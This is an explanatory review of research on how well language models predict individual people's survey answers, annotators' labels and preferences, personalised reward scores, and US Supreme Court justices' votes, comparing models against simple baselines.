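A simulation can score well just by predicting what most people say, so Ahn and colleagues looked at how people's answers deviated from each question's average. Using simulated answers from four public datasets, they checked how well the predicted deviations matched the real ones. They also estimated how much of the real deviations anyone could have predicted.

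### Taking an answer apart

Suppose three editors, Ana, Ben and Carla, each rate two summaries from 0 to 100. One summary is lively but contains a wrong date. The other is accurate but dull. These invented ratings break down as follows:

| Editor and summary | Rating | Average | Deviation | Noise | Stable signal | General tendency | Person-and-question part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, lively | 50 | 70 | −20 | +5 | −25 | −10 | −15 |
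| Ana, dull | 50 | 50 | 0 | −5 | +5 | −10 | +15 |
| Ben, lively | 75 | 70 | +5 | −5 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Ben, dull | 40 | 50 | −10 | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Carla, lively | 85 | 70 | +15 | 0 | +15 | +10 | +5 |
| Carla, dull | 60 | 50 | +10 | +5 | +5 | +10 | −5 |

The editors give the lively summary 70 on average and Ana gives it 50, so her deviation is −20. Part of each deviation is *noise*, which changes if you ask again. Ana was in a good mood when she read the summary and gave it 5 points more than she usually would. Without those 5 points, her deviation would have been −25, which is the *stable signal*, the part that would still be there next month.

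The stable signal also has two parts. The first is Ana's *general tendency* to be strict, which usually puts her ratings 10 points below the average editor's across both summaries. The second is the *person-and-question part*. Errors bother Ana more than dullness does, so she rates the summary with the wrong date 15 points lower, and the dull one 15 points higher, than you would expect from her strictness alone. A simulation based only on her strictness would predict 40 for the dull summary, but she usually gives it 55, which is 5 points above the average editor's rating.

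Altogether:

answer = question average + general tendency + person-and-question part + noise

A single answer can't reveal these parts, because a deviation of −20 could be all conviction or all mood. But if many people answer the same questions twice, researchers can estimate how large each part is overall. Provided the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, only the stable signal makes a person's two deviations resemble each other. The correlation between them then equals the stable share of the variation:

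stable share = variance of stable signal ÷ (variance of stable signal + variance of noise)

### The average beats the models

Two of the four datasets are the Columbia mega-study and Twin-2K-500, the earlier survey of the same panel. The other two are the 2016 American National Election Studies, a political survey, and SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments. Ahn and colleagues tested the simulations that the original researchers had built.

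| Dataset and model | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of predicting the average | Variation in deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study, GPT-4.1 | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| Election survey, GPT-3 | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

The last column is the squared correlation between predicted and real deviations, pooled over all people and questions.

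Predicting the average for everyone was more accurate than the model in all four datasets. But the model has to estimate that average, and in the mega-study GPT-4.1's estimates were off by almost 9 points out of 100. A model could therefore do worse than the baseline even if its profiles were useful.

Correcting GPT-4.1's mistakes about the averages raises the share of deviations it explains in the mega-study only from 4.4% to 5.7%. Its errors also tended to be largest on the questions where people disagreed most, as you would expect from a predictor that gives everyone roughly the same answer.

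Still, the small share that the models explain is real. Ahn and colleagues reassigned the mega-study predictions to other participants in the same study 10,000 times, and the share explained never rose above 0.04%. So the profiles give the model a little information about the particular person.

The first test of Twin-2K-500 also looks less encouraging against this baseline. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that test, the simulations had a normalised accuracy of 89%, compared with 93% for predicting the average.

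### Most of what the models miss is stable

People's inconsistency explains only part of the failure to predict what sets them apart. Twin-2K-500 asked the same people the same questions about four weeks apart, and 61.2% of the variation in their deviations was stable. No predictor could be expected to explain the other 38.8%. The model explained 5.3% of the variation, or about 9% of the stable part.

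Of the 61.2 points of stable variation, 6.4 came from general tendencies and 54.8 were specific to the person and question. The model recovered about a third of the variation from general tendencies but only a tenth of the variation specific to the person and question. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 88% and 58%, respectively.

The ratio of 8.5 to 1 depends heavily on which questions the survey asks. For ten questions about people's own support for policies, the ratio was about 3 to 1, and Ahn and colleagues estimate 3.6 to 1 for the mega-study.

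The person-and-question part is also less idiosyncratic than it sounds. A person's general tendency is her average deviation, so someone who rates every conservative policy high and every liberal policy low can have a general tendency of zero. Her ideology then counts entirely toward the person-and-question part, even though one fact about her would predict much of it. In the mega-study, predictions from demographics alone recovered none of the general tendency but 3.1 points of the person-and-question part. Using the full profile raised that only to 4.3 points.

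Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found a similar weakness in 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500. Among people who had seen the same version of an experiment, the simulations barely predicted who would answer higher, with a median correlation of 0.028. In an experiment on framing, where the wording of a choice changes what people choose, the simulations produced an effect of 0.94 standard deviations, reasonably close to the real 0.76, but the correlation between individual predictions and answers was only 0.003.

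Such weak correlations make the simulations nearly useless for replacing participants. Researchers can combine real answers with predictions for additional people, but even with unlimited predictions, the variance of the estimate falls by at most about the square of the correlation. The highest correlation in the 12 experiments was 0.26, which would improve the estimate about as much as recruiting 7% more people.

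Wang and colleagues used the same released predictions as Ahn and colleagues, so their result is not an independent replication. Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the decomposition or repeated it on new data. But *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar finding for models that predicted people's answers to a personality questionnaire from their writing. Many models had low average errors because their predictions stayed close to the population average. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

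### Is the information missing, or does the model fail to use it?

A model may miss how a person's judgments differ from other people's because her profile contains nothing relevant, in which case a better profile would help. Better models or training would help if the model fails to use the relevant information it has.

To see what information the profiles contained, Ahn and colleagues used ridge regression, which predicts an answer from a weighted sum of many inputs and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns. The inputs came from the same records as the profiles. For each question, they fitted the regression to some participants' answers and used it to predict those of others. In the mega-study, the regression explained 9.0% of the variation in deviations, compared with 4.4% for the language model. In Twin-2K-500, it explained 15.4%, compared with the language model's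 5.3%.

For Twin-2K-500, the language model explained roughly 5 of about 61 points of stable variation, and the regression explained at least 10 more using the same records. The other 46 or so are either absent from the records or present in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick up. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, but missing information probably accounts for more of the failure.

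Some of the 10 points the language model left unused reflect information that only the regression had. The regression could learn from other people's answers that, for example, people with a certain personality score tend to answer higher, while the language model had to infer that connection without seeing those answers. Nobody has those answers for a new question, and a human expert with the same records might not do much better than the model.

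In Park and colleagues' study, a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, was given people's survey answers as its profile and achieved about three-quarters of the decision trees' gain in accuracy over always guessing the most common answer. In Twin-2K-500, the language model explained about a third as much variation as the regression. Accuracy and variation explained are different measures, but the model in Park's study seems to have used a larger share of the information in its profile. Possible reasons are that the model is newer and that its profile matched the questions more closely.

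### Policy questions and everything else

In Twin-2K-500, how much the model captured of what sets a person apart depended on the question. On the ten questions about people's own support for policies, it recovered 13.4 of 55.7 points of person-and-question variation, or about a quarter. On 29 other questions, it recovered 0.4 of 49.7 points, or less than 1%. People answered both sets quite consistently, so noise in their answers cannot explain the difference.

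A third set of questions asked participants to estimate how much of the public supported the same ten policies. The model recovered 1.5 of 33.9 points. It is much easier to infer from someone's profile whether she supports a policy than how popular she thinks it is.

The election survey shows a similar pattern. GPT-3 explained about 19% of the variation in party identification and 21% in ideology, but almost none in patriotism. The relatively high 10.8% for that survey therefore comes mostly from two closely related political questions.

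These gaps suggest that the profiles contained little information relevant to many of the questions. But they would also appear if the model knew how demographics relate to policy views and didn't know how a psychological test relates to an unfamiliar scenario, so Ahn and colleagues don't settle on a cause. Running the ridge regression on the 29 other questions alone would help distinguish these explanations. If it also explained almost nothing, the profiles probably lacked the information.

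Wang and colleagues argue that missing information is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They tested six models on a survey of Democrats and Republicans, who rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them. A person's party is obviously relevant to these answers, yet the highest average correlation was 0.22, from GPT-5.4, compared with 0.19 for the older GPT-4.1 mini.

This test is hard for the models because the correlations compare people within the same party, so telling a model someone's party cannot raise them. To do well, the model would have to use details such as age, education and ideology to predict which Democrats feel more hostile than others, and those details may not be enough to predict this.

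How a profile is organized might also affect accuracy. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) notes that a summary of the Twin-2K-500 records gave worse predictions than the full records, whereas summaries of Park's interviews predicted almost as well as the full interviews. It infers that accuracy depends on organization as well as length. A simpler explanation is that the Twin-2K-500 summary left out answers that were useful for prediction.

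### Fine-tuning widened the answers without matching them to people

Training models on real examples reduced the person-and-question variation they recovered, although it should help if models don't know how profiles relate to answers. In the mega-study, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier survey answers. This largely fixed one known distortion, raising the spread of simulated answers on a typical question from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But the person-and-question variation that the model recovered fell from 4.3 points to 1.7. With a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini in Twin-2K-500, it fell from 5.7 points to 0.5.

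Adding random numbers to a set of predictions widens their spread without adding any information about individuals. If we widened the original mega-study predictions this way, from 63% to 93% of the human spread, the variation recovered would be multiplied by about (0.63 ÷ 0.93)², or 0.46, and fall from 4.3 points to 2.0. The fine-tuned model recovered 1.7 points, so fine-tuning had roughly the same effect on predicting individual differences as adding random numbers would have.

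In Twin-2K-500, the spread rose from 58% to 72%. By the same calculation, that should have caused a fall to about 3.7 points. The actual fall was to 0.5, so fine-tuning must also have made the model worse at what it had been getting right.

Both fine-tuned models also became worse at predicting which questions get high answers. The correlation between predicted and real average answers fell from 0.77 to 0.59 in the mega-study and from 0.70 to 0.29 in Twin-2K-500. Peng and colleagues noticed that their fine-tuned model followed instructions less well. These two results may show only that fine-tuning can go wrong.

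SocSci210 is a better test of whether the training carries over to new questions. Its researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, a model anyone can download, on 170 of the 210 studies and kept 40 back. They released two versions, trained by different methods:

| Model | Variation explained, training studies | Variation explained, new studies |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to reproduce people's answers | 7.6% | 0.7% |
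| Trained to prefer people's answers over alternatives | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, not fine-tuned on these studies | 1.5% | 1.8% |

The version that did best on the training studies did worst on the new ones. Its 7.6% score may partly reflect memorized answers, since it includes answers from the training data. Neither trained version had a clear advantage over an ordinary model on new studies.

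Fine-tuning did help in Park and colleagues' study, raising Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy with the full profile from 69.0% to 75.2%. It probably helped because the model, like ridge regression, had other participants' answers to the same questions and could learn from them what a profile implies for a particular question. The SocSci210 results suggest that this knowledge doesn't easily transfer to questions nobody has answered yet.

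### What interviews might change

The main models in Ahn and colleagues' analysis were older than Claude Opus 5.5, and none of the profiles contained a long interview. The models' age is probably the smaller problem, because in the mega-study GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro explained less of the variation than GPT-4.1 did.

Predictions based on interviews seem to capture more of what sets a person apart. Park and colleagues report some within-question correlations, which are easier to compare with the figures above than overall accuracy is. For personality traits, the interview simulations' scores correlated 0.56 with people's own, explaining about 31% of the differences between people. For choices in the economic games, the correlation was 0.11, explaining about 1%. When people were retested, their results correlated 0.86 with their original ones for personality and 0.44 for the games. Personality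 scores are easier to predict than single answers because each one averages several questions, which reduces noise. Even so, 31% is far higher than any result in the four datasets, while the result for the games is as poor as the worst of them.

On survey questions with ordered answers, the interview simulations had a latent correlation of 0.57 with people's answers, or 0.66 after correction for noise. Squaring the corrected figure suggests they captured about 44% of the stable differences in people's underlying opinions, compared with 9% of the stable differences in Twin-2K-500. Using latent correlations exaggerates the gap, but the difference is probably still large.

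Part of the advantage of interviews comes from people mentioning their views during the interview. The transcript then works much like an earlier answer to the same question, and earlier answers recovered 58% of the person-and-question part in Twin-2K-500. It would be more impressive if interviews also helped a model predict stable views that the person had never hinted at. Interviews had a five-point advantage in accuracy on questions where the person had given no hint, but this doesn't show how much of the person-and-question part they recovered.

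Researchers could find out how much of what sets a person apart the predictions capture, and they wouldn't need the private transcripts. Park's participants answered the survey twice, and academics can apply for access to their answers and those of every simulation.

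## How accurately do models predict an individual rater's labels and preferences?

AI developers pay large numbers of people to label examples, such as by marking whether a comment is offensive or which of two chatbot replies is better. Researchers call these people annotators or raters. They should be some of the easiest people to predict, because a rater has often judged dozens of cases of the same kind, whereas a survey simulation usually has to infer someone's answer from loosely related facts about them.

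### Why raters disagree

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 papers, traces disagreement between raters to the text, the task and the raters. A text may be ambiguous or lack context. The instructions may be vague, and a fine-grained scale produces more disagreement than a yes/no question. Raters also make mistakes, get tired, or rush because they earn more by finishing quickly.

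Other disagreements reflect taste or values. For example, community members and academics label gang-related language differently, and people's moral values influence what they find offensive more than their region or culture does. These differences recur from one text to the next, so a model can learn to predict them, unlike random slips.

In one study cited by the survey, raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If all the labels were yes/no and every inconsistency were random, a rater would give her usual label about 85% of the time, and we couldn't expect even a perfect model of her to predict her labels more accurately than that.

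### What a merged label leaves out

Developers usually merge the labels for each text by majority vote. Suppose Ana and four other people rate a joke, and three of the five call it harmless. The merged label is "harmless", just as it would be if all five had agreed. If Ana objects to every joke of this kind, a model trained on the merged labels cannot learn that. The majority may also be wrong, because non-experts can outnumber experts on complex tasks.

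Merging does cancel out some careless mistakes. A family of statistical models that goes back to 1979 does this more cleverly than a vote, by estimating each rater's error rates together with the correct label:

chance of a label = f(correct label, rater's error rates)

But these models still treat every disagreement as somebody's error. Newer ones drop the assumption that each text has one correct label, and predict each rater's label directly:

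chance of a label = f(text, rater)

Some models use one network to process the text and produce a separate output for each rater. Others represent each rater as a list of numbers learned from that rater's labels, which is more practical when there are thousands of raters with only a few labels each. Anyone who needs a single label can combine the predictions afterwards and choose which raters' predictions to count.

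A model can also predict how divided raters will be without predicting who will say what. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested such predictions on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. They compared asking a language model what percentage of raters would apply a label with asking it for the most likely label ten times and counting the answers. Asking for the percentage predicted the real split more accurately in more than 90% of comparisons.

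DeepSeek's early-2025 reasoning models, trained on problems with a single correct answer, did badly on the texts that people disagreed about most. They beat their ordinary chat counterparts in only 18% of comparisons. The ordinary models improved when told to reason step by step first, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. Newer models may behave differently.

### A rater's number is more useful than her demographics

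In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, on labels from 2,614 American raters. The raters judged how intimate or positive tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite emails were and how safe chatbot conversations were. Raters gave about 350 labels each in the safety task and 40 to 50 in the others.

One version of the model received only the text. Another also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, and a third received an arbitrary number for the rater, such as "unique identifier 72". During training, the model can use the number to learn how that rater tends to label.

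On new texts labeled by the same raters, demographics improved the models' predictions a little in all five tasks. The rater's number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the number made no substantial difference. The researchers then tested the models on raters who were absent from training. The number could not help here because it had not appeared in training. Demographics hardly helped either, although they should have if the models had learned how, for example, age relates to taking offence.

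Demographics had helped in the first test because they often identified a single person. Only one rater in the intimacy task was a Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with no more than a high-school education, so his description distinguished him from every other rater. Adding demographics improved predictions most for raters with unique combinations like his, and did not consistently improve them for raters with common combinations, such as the 16 white women aged 18 to 24 with college degrees.

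Orlikowski and colleagues also suggest that people with rare demographic combinations may have had experiences that affect their labels more strongly. Even if so, this wouldn't help predict a new rater's labels, because the model would have nobody similar to learn from. The result also fits Park and colleagues' survey, where demographics barely helped.

Knowing who the rater was helped most on texts that divided the raters. When given the rater's number, the model predicted the mix of labels almost as well on these texts as on texts the raters agreed about, except in the offensiveness task.

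*The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) reports results for two smaller datasets. In one, six people labeled 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration for hate speech. Three were Muslims or immigrants in the UK, and three were researchers with a Western background. The paper measures how well models predicted their individual labels using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A model given only the tweets scored 68.6, and one given the tweets and told who the rater was scored 77.6.

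On the second dataset, which contained abusive messages to chatbots, the same information raised the score only from 85.9 to 88.5. Its raters agreed with each other much more, so there was less to gain from distinguishing between them.

Llama 2, a model from 2023, did not reproduce the disagreements among the six people who labeled the Brexit tweets when it played six characters matching their descriptions. On a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the people scored 0.35, while the characters scored between 0.58 and 0.81, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. The wording of the task may explain part of this gap. At least one version of the prompt asked about hate "towards Brexit" rather than whether a tweet about Brexit is hate speech.

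### People who disagree with other raters

Even with past labels to learn from, models predict some raters much less accurately than others. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and compared the errors for different raters. The algorithms included simple averages, networks with a separate output for each rater, and methods like those that streaming services use to predict film ratings. None was a prompted language model, because in early trials prompting cost too much and was no more accurate.

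The researchers first calculated how often each rater disagreed with the others:

disagreement on a text = other raters who gave a different label ÷ other raters who labeled the text

If Ana and one other person object to the joke and three people don't, her disagreement on that text is 3/4. Her overall score is the average over all the texts she labeled.

Raters with higher disagreement scores were harder to predict. With ratings expressed on a scale from 0 to 1, the average squared error rose by 0.025 for each additional standard deviation of disagreement (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a scale from 0 to 100, that is an increase of 250 squared points. If an algorithm's typical error were 20 points for an average rater, it would be about 25 points for a rater whose disagreement score was one standard deviation higher.

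Some of this is inevitable because two of the 15 algorithms ignore who is rating and predict an average, which will be further off for people who are far from the average. But the result held when the researchers left out the averages, or any other family of algorithms.

A bigger difficulty is that the disagreement score doesn't distinguish raters with firm, unusual standards, as Ana may have, from raters who click at random. A good algorithm should be able to learn Ana's standards, but no algorithm could predict random clicks. To find out whether the algorithms fail people with unusual but consistent views, researchers would have to ask the raters to label some texts twice. Until then, Lowmanstone and colleagues' conclusion that existing algorithms are biased towards people with popular opinions seems premature.

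Lowmanstone and colleagues also expected algorithms to do better on people who had supplied more labels, but found no significant effect. This may not conflict with Orlikowski's result, because the two studies made different comparisons. Orlikowski and colleagues compared having a rater's past labels with having none, while Lowmanstone and colleagues compared people who had all supplied at least one label. Those who supplied many may differ in other ways. For instance, a person who labels hundreds of texts might be rushing.

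Adding labels from the same person can still help, as it did when Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 more of a patient's past treatment choices. So Lowmanstone and colleagues' study can't establish their suggestion that people who share less data are unlikely to get much worse predictions. To test this, they would need to hide some of a rater's labels and see whether the predictions for that rater got worse.

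### Imitating a rater's explanations

Two raters can choose the same label for different reasons. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the reasons as well as the labels. In one of their two tasks, four people judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each decision. For example, one rater thought "He's a bad lot" left it undetermined whether he is dishonest, because a bad person can be honest.

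Each rater had recognisable habits, but they were hard to see in a single answer. A simple classifier given one label and explanation could tell which of the four raters had written it about 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 such answers from the same rater, it was right 96% of the time.

The researchers then had a small open model, Qwen3-4B, imitate each rater on new sentences. A larger language model compared each imitation with what the four raters had written about the same sentences and picked the rater whose writing the imitation most resembled.

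| What the small model had to go on | Same label as the rater | Matched to the right rater |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the rater | 47.2% | 23.7% |
| Written summary of the rater's habits | 49.2% | 24.0% |
| 50 past answers | 53.5% | 26.5% |
| Summary and 50 past answers | 54.5% | 28.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the rater's answers | 63.8% | 30.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then training on contrasts | 62.7% | 32.8% |

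The last method shows the model two people's explanations for the same label and trains it to prefer the one by the person it is imitating. This made the explanations slightly easier to recognise as that person's but did not improve the labels. The recognition rate was 32.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The imitations were easier to recognise in the other task, where raters scored how closely two texts matched in meaning, and the same method reached 56%.

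The gap between prompting and fine-tuning is probably smaller than the table suggests, because fine-tuning used hundreds of answers from each rater, while the prompts contained only 50. Chen and colleagues also tried prompting much larger models, which closed part of the gap, especially on labels. Each task had only four raters, so it is unclear how well the method would distinguish between hundreds of people.

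### From a shared score to a personal one

An ordinary reward model gives each output one score, shared by all raters. It predicts preferences from these scores using a formula called the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer summary A and 30% prefer summary B. The model fits these preferences best when it scores A about 0.85 higher than B, since 1/(1 + e^−0.85) is about 70%. This matches the group's split, but the model predicts A for every individual rater, so it is wrong about 30% of them.

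A personalised reward model adds a term for each user. Write s for the shared score and d for Ana's personal adjustment:

P(Ana prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−([s(A) + d(A)] − [s(B) + d(B)]))

Say A is lively but contains a wrong date, and B is accurate but dull. The shared scores are 2 for A and 1 for B, so a typical rater has a 73% chance of preferring A. Ana minds errors, so her adjustment is −2 for A and 0 for B. This gives her scores of 0 and 1, and a 27% chance of preferring A.

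If Ana were equally strict about both summaries, the two adjustments would cancel and the prediction would not change. Accounting for a rater's overall strictness therefore doesn't make a personalised reward model more accurate. The model has to capture how the rater reacts to particular features of particular outputs. In Ahn and colleagues' analysis, survey simulations recovered this part of people's judgment worst.

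Developers can estimate the adjustment by putting Ana's past choices, or a written summary of them, in the prompt. They can also compress her choices into a list of numbers that the model takes as an extra input, though this may lose detail. Or they can change some of the model's parameters for her, which usually takes more computing power and can go wrong when she has made only a few choices.

### Can they predict which reply a user will choose?

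The best evidence would come from real users' choices. Two public sources record them: Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from different chatbots, and PRISM, a dataset of individual people's feedback on chatbots. The SynthesizeMe paper, which presents a method that gives the reward model a written persona of each user, draws on both for its benchmark, PersonalRewardBench. The benchmark therefore tests how well a model predicts real people's preferences. Two newer studies report accuracy on artificial preferences instead, so they are weaker evidence about real users.

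Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, used simulated users. In two of their datasets, UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, different users care about different qualities in a reply. In the third, PersonalLLM, each user's preferences come from a different mixture of existing reward models. These are the results for reward models built on a very small version of Qwen:

| Reward model | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
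|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all users | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| User's past choices in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| Parameters adjusted to past choices | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

Putting a user's past choices in the prompt barely helped, even though the researchers had trained the model to use them. To find out why, they swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on those choices, so that the user appeared to want the opposite. About 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same.

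The model did use the past choices, which raised its accuracy on its UF-P-2 training examples from 48% to 97%. It may have relied on shortcuts, such as the questions a user had asked before, without learning which replies the user liked. That would resemble the result for Orlikowski's raters, whose demographics served to identify them as individuals.

The method in the last row makes the direction of each choice count. In simplified form, it works like this:

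personal score = shared score + c × Σ(similarity to a chosen reply − similarity to the rejected one)

The sum runs over the user's past choices, and c is a positive constant. Similarity means how closely the model's internal representations of two replies match. A new reply gains points for resembling replies the user chose and loses points for resembling those she rejected. Reversing all her past choices changes the adjustment's sign but not its size. In the experiment, this reversal changed 78% of the correct predictions, compared with 14% when the choices were only in the prompt.

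This is a real improvement for the simulated users, but simulated users follow more regular rules than people do. The underlying models were also very small, with about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and a larger model might make better use of past choices in its prompt.

The second study, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), is a different benchmark from the similarly named PersonalRewardBench. It contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a written rubric of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the rubric and another that avoided it. The users never chose between the two answers. A reward model is counted as correct if it picks the one that followed the rubric.

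The best score was 75.94%, by Gemini 3 Flash on questions about lifestyle and personal development. But the main comparison left out the users' profiles, because ordinary reward models are not trained to use them. The score therefore shows how often a model picks the right answer without information about the person, so it is closer to a baseline than to a measure of personalisation.

| Predictor | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
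|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style alone, better of two classifiers | 65.0% | 64.5% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without the profile | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with the profile and rubric | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

A model can beat 50% without knowing the user because many people want similar things. If a user asks about a problem at work and her rubric mentions talking to her supervisor, most other people would probably want that advice too. The answers that avoided the rubric were also slightly worse in general. On society questions, human raters rated their helpfulness 4.30 out of 5, compared with 4.97 for the others.

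Writing style also gave some clues to the correct choice. Ma and colleagues trained simple classifiers on features such as sentence length and the frequency of common words like "the", and the classifiers were right up to 65% of the time. They argue that this is too low for style to explain the results, and rewording the answers hardly changed the scores of the six reward models they checked. Gemini 3 Flash may have had an extra advantage because it wrote the answers.

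The near-perfect scores in the last row show that the task is easy once the model is told what the user wants. Inferring that from the user's history is much harder. Adding the raw history to the prompt made ordinary reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues also trained a separate model to turn the history into a list of likely criteria. Given that list instead of the raw history, the reward models recovered the lost accuracy and often did better than with no information about the user.

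They also trained personalised reward models on real choices from Chatbot Arena and tested them on the rubric-based pairs. Their version of SynthesizeMe, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored between 58% and 62%, and adding a persona changed the score by at most about one percentage point. These results are a poor test of the original SynthesizeMe, because they had to adapt it to a benchmark with only one question per user.

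## How accurately do models predict court judges and other experts?

Court judges ought to be easier to predict than survey respondents, because they decide similar disputes for years, publish their reasons, and are supposed to follow rules that a model can read. The nine justices of the US Supreme Court are especially convenient to study because the Court publishes each justice's vote.

Most U.S. Supreme Court cases come from a lower court, and each justice votes to affirm or reverse that court's decision. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) collected fifteen terms of these cases, about 1,000 decisions and 9,000 votes. He fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open Meta model, on the earlier terms and kept the 2024 term for testing. Other language models summarized each case's lower-court decision, written arguments and transcript of the oral argument, the hearing where justices question the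 lawyers. From these summaries, the fine-tuned model estimated each justice's chance of voting to reverse. Its input included no news coverage and nothing from after the hearing.

| Predictor, 2024 term | Votes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Older statistical model, using facts known by the hearing | 68% | 73% |
| Fine-tuned model without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
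| Fine-tuned model | 74% | 82% |
| Human crowd | 80% | 76% |

Always guessing "reverse" is the most-common-answer baseline for the Court. It does well because the Court chooses its cases, and mostly chooses ones it suspects the lower court got wrong. The human crowd comes from FantasySCOTUS, a website where people compete to predict the justices' votes. Its members had an advantage over the model because they could read commentary and wait until just before the decision to predict.

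The model's lead over the crowd on cases, which Stiglitz emphasizes, amounts to only about three of the term's 56 cases. Even its lead over always guessing "reverse" could be luck. Those two methods differed only in the nine cases where the model predicted that the Court would affirm. The model was right about seven of them, which put it five cases ahead. If neither method were really better, they would split nine cases at least that unevenly about 18% of the time.

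The vote results are more reliable because there were 501 votes, although votes in the same case are not independent. On votes, the model beat the baseline by nine points, and the crowd beat the model by about six. A justice votes on a case only once, so there is no retest agreement to compare these figures with, and we don't know how much better a perfect predictor could have done.

Fine-tuning may not be necessary. Stiglitz cites a study by Haim and colleagues, who simply prompted several general-purpose models to predict the 2023 term. The models got between 76% and 82% of cases right, slightly fewer than that year's human crowd.

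Human forecasters have sometimes done worse. Before the hearings of the 2002 term, Ruger and colleagues asked 83 law professors and appellate lawyers to predict cases in their own fields. According to Stiglitz, the experts predicted 59% of case outcomes correctly, or 66% when the researchers took a vote of the experts on each case. A simple algorithm that used six facts about each case predicted 75% correctly.

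### Winning on cases while losing on votes

To predict the outcome of a case, you only need to predict which side gets the majority, so one forecaster can get more votes right than another but fewer cases. Suppose the Court decides three cases, all 9–0. Dev predicts 7–2 for the correct side each time. He gets 21 of 27 votes right, or 78%, and all three cases. Eve predicts every vote correctly in two cases but gets five wrong in the third, so she picks the wrong side. She gets 22 votes right, or 81%, but only two of the three cases.

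Something like this must have happened in 2024, when the crowd predicted more votes correctly but the model predicted more cases correctly. Predicting cases is more useful to a lawyer who wants to know whether her client will win. But votes are the better measure of how well a model predicts a particular person, and the crowd was clearly ahead on votes.

The model was weakest at predicting affirmances. It correctly predicted 39 of the 41 reversals but only 7 of the 15 affirmances, including just one of the six unanimous ones. Its misses included *TikTok v. Garland*, in which all nine justices upheld the law that threatened to ban the app. When the evidence in a case was weak, the model seems to have predicted reversal, the Court's usual decision.

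The model also gives probabilities, which Stiglitz evaluates with the Brier score. If p is the predicted chance of a vote to reverse, and the outcome is 1 for reverse and 0 for affirm, then:

Brier score = average of (p − outcome)²

The model scored 0.17 on votes, where lower is better. Stiglitz compares this with 0.35 for a forecaster who is always certain of a reversal. A forecaster who gave every vote a 65% chance of reversal would score 0.23 without knowing anything about the justices or the cases, so about two-thirds of the apparent improvement comes from not being overconfident.

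### Which justices can the model predict?

Stiglitz reports that Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, the two most liberal justices, were the easiest to predict, at 86%, and that Samuel Alito was the hardest, at 67%. These figures also need a baseline, because some justices vote to reverse much more often than others. Stiglitz doesn't give each justice's rate, but his other statistics imply it to within a percentage point or two.

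| Justice | Model's accuracy | Always guessing "reverse" | Gain in points | Help from oral argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotomayor | 86% | 69% | 17 | 10 points or more |
| Gorsuch | 70% | 55% | 15 | 10 points or more |
| Jackson | 86% | 72% | 14 | 10 points or more |
| Alito | 67% | 56% | 11 | Little or none |
| Thomas | 70% | 59% | 11 | Little or none |
| Kagan | 71% | 65% | 6 | Modest |
| Barrett | 70% | 66% | 4 | Little or none |
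| Roberts | 77% | 74% | 3 | Modest |
| Kavanaugh | 74% | 74% | 0 | Little or none |

The ranking changes once we account for how often each justice votes to reverse. The model predicted Brett Kavanaugh's votes with 74% accuracy, but he votes to reverse about 74% of the time, so the model did no better than always guessing "reverse". Alito's votes are more evenly divided, so the model had to learn something about when he votes to reverse to reach 67%. Each justice cast only 53 to 57 votes, so small differences in the table mean little.

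To measure how much oral argument improved predictions, Stiglitz trained a second version of the model without it. Accuracy fell from 74% to 70% on votes and from 82% to 71% on cases. A lawyer preparing for a hearing would have to use the version without oral argument, which predicted one fewer case correctly than always guessing "reverse" would have.

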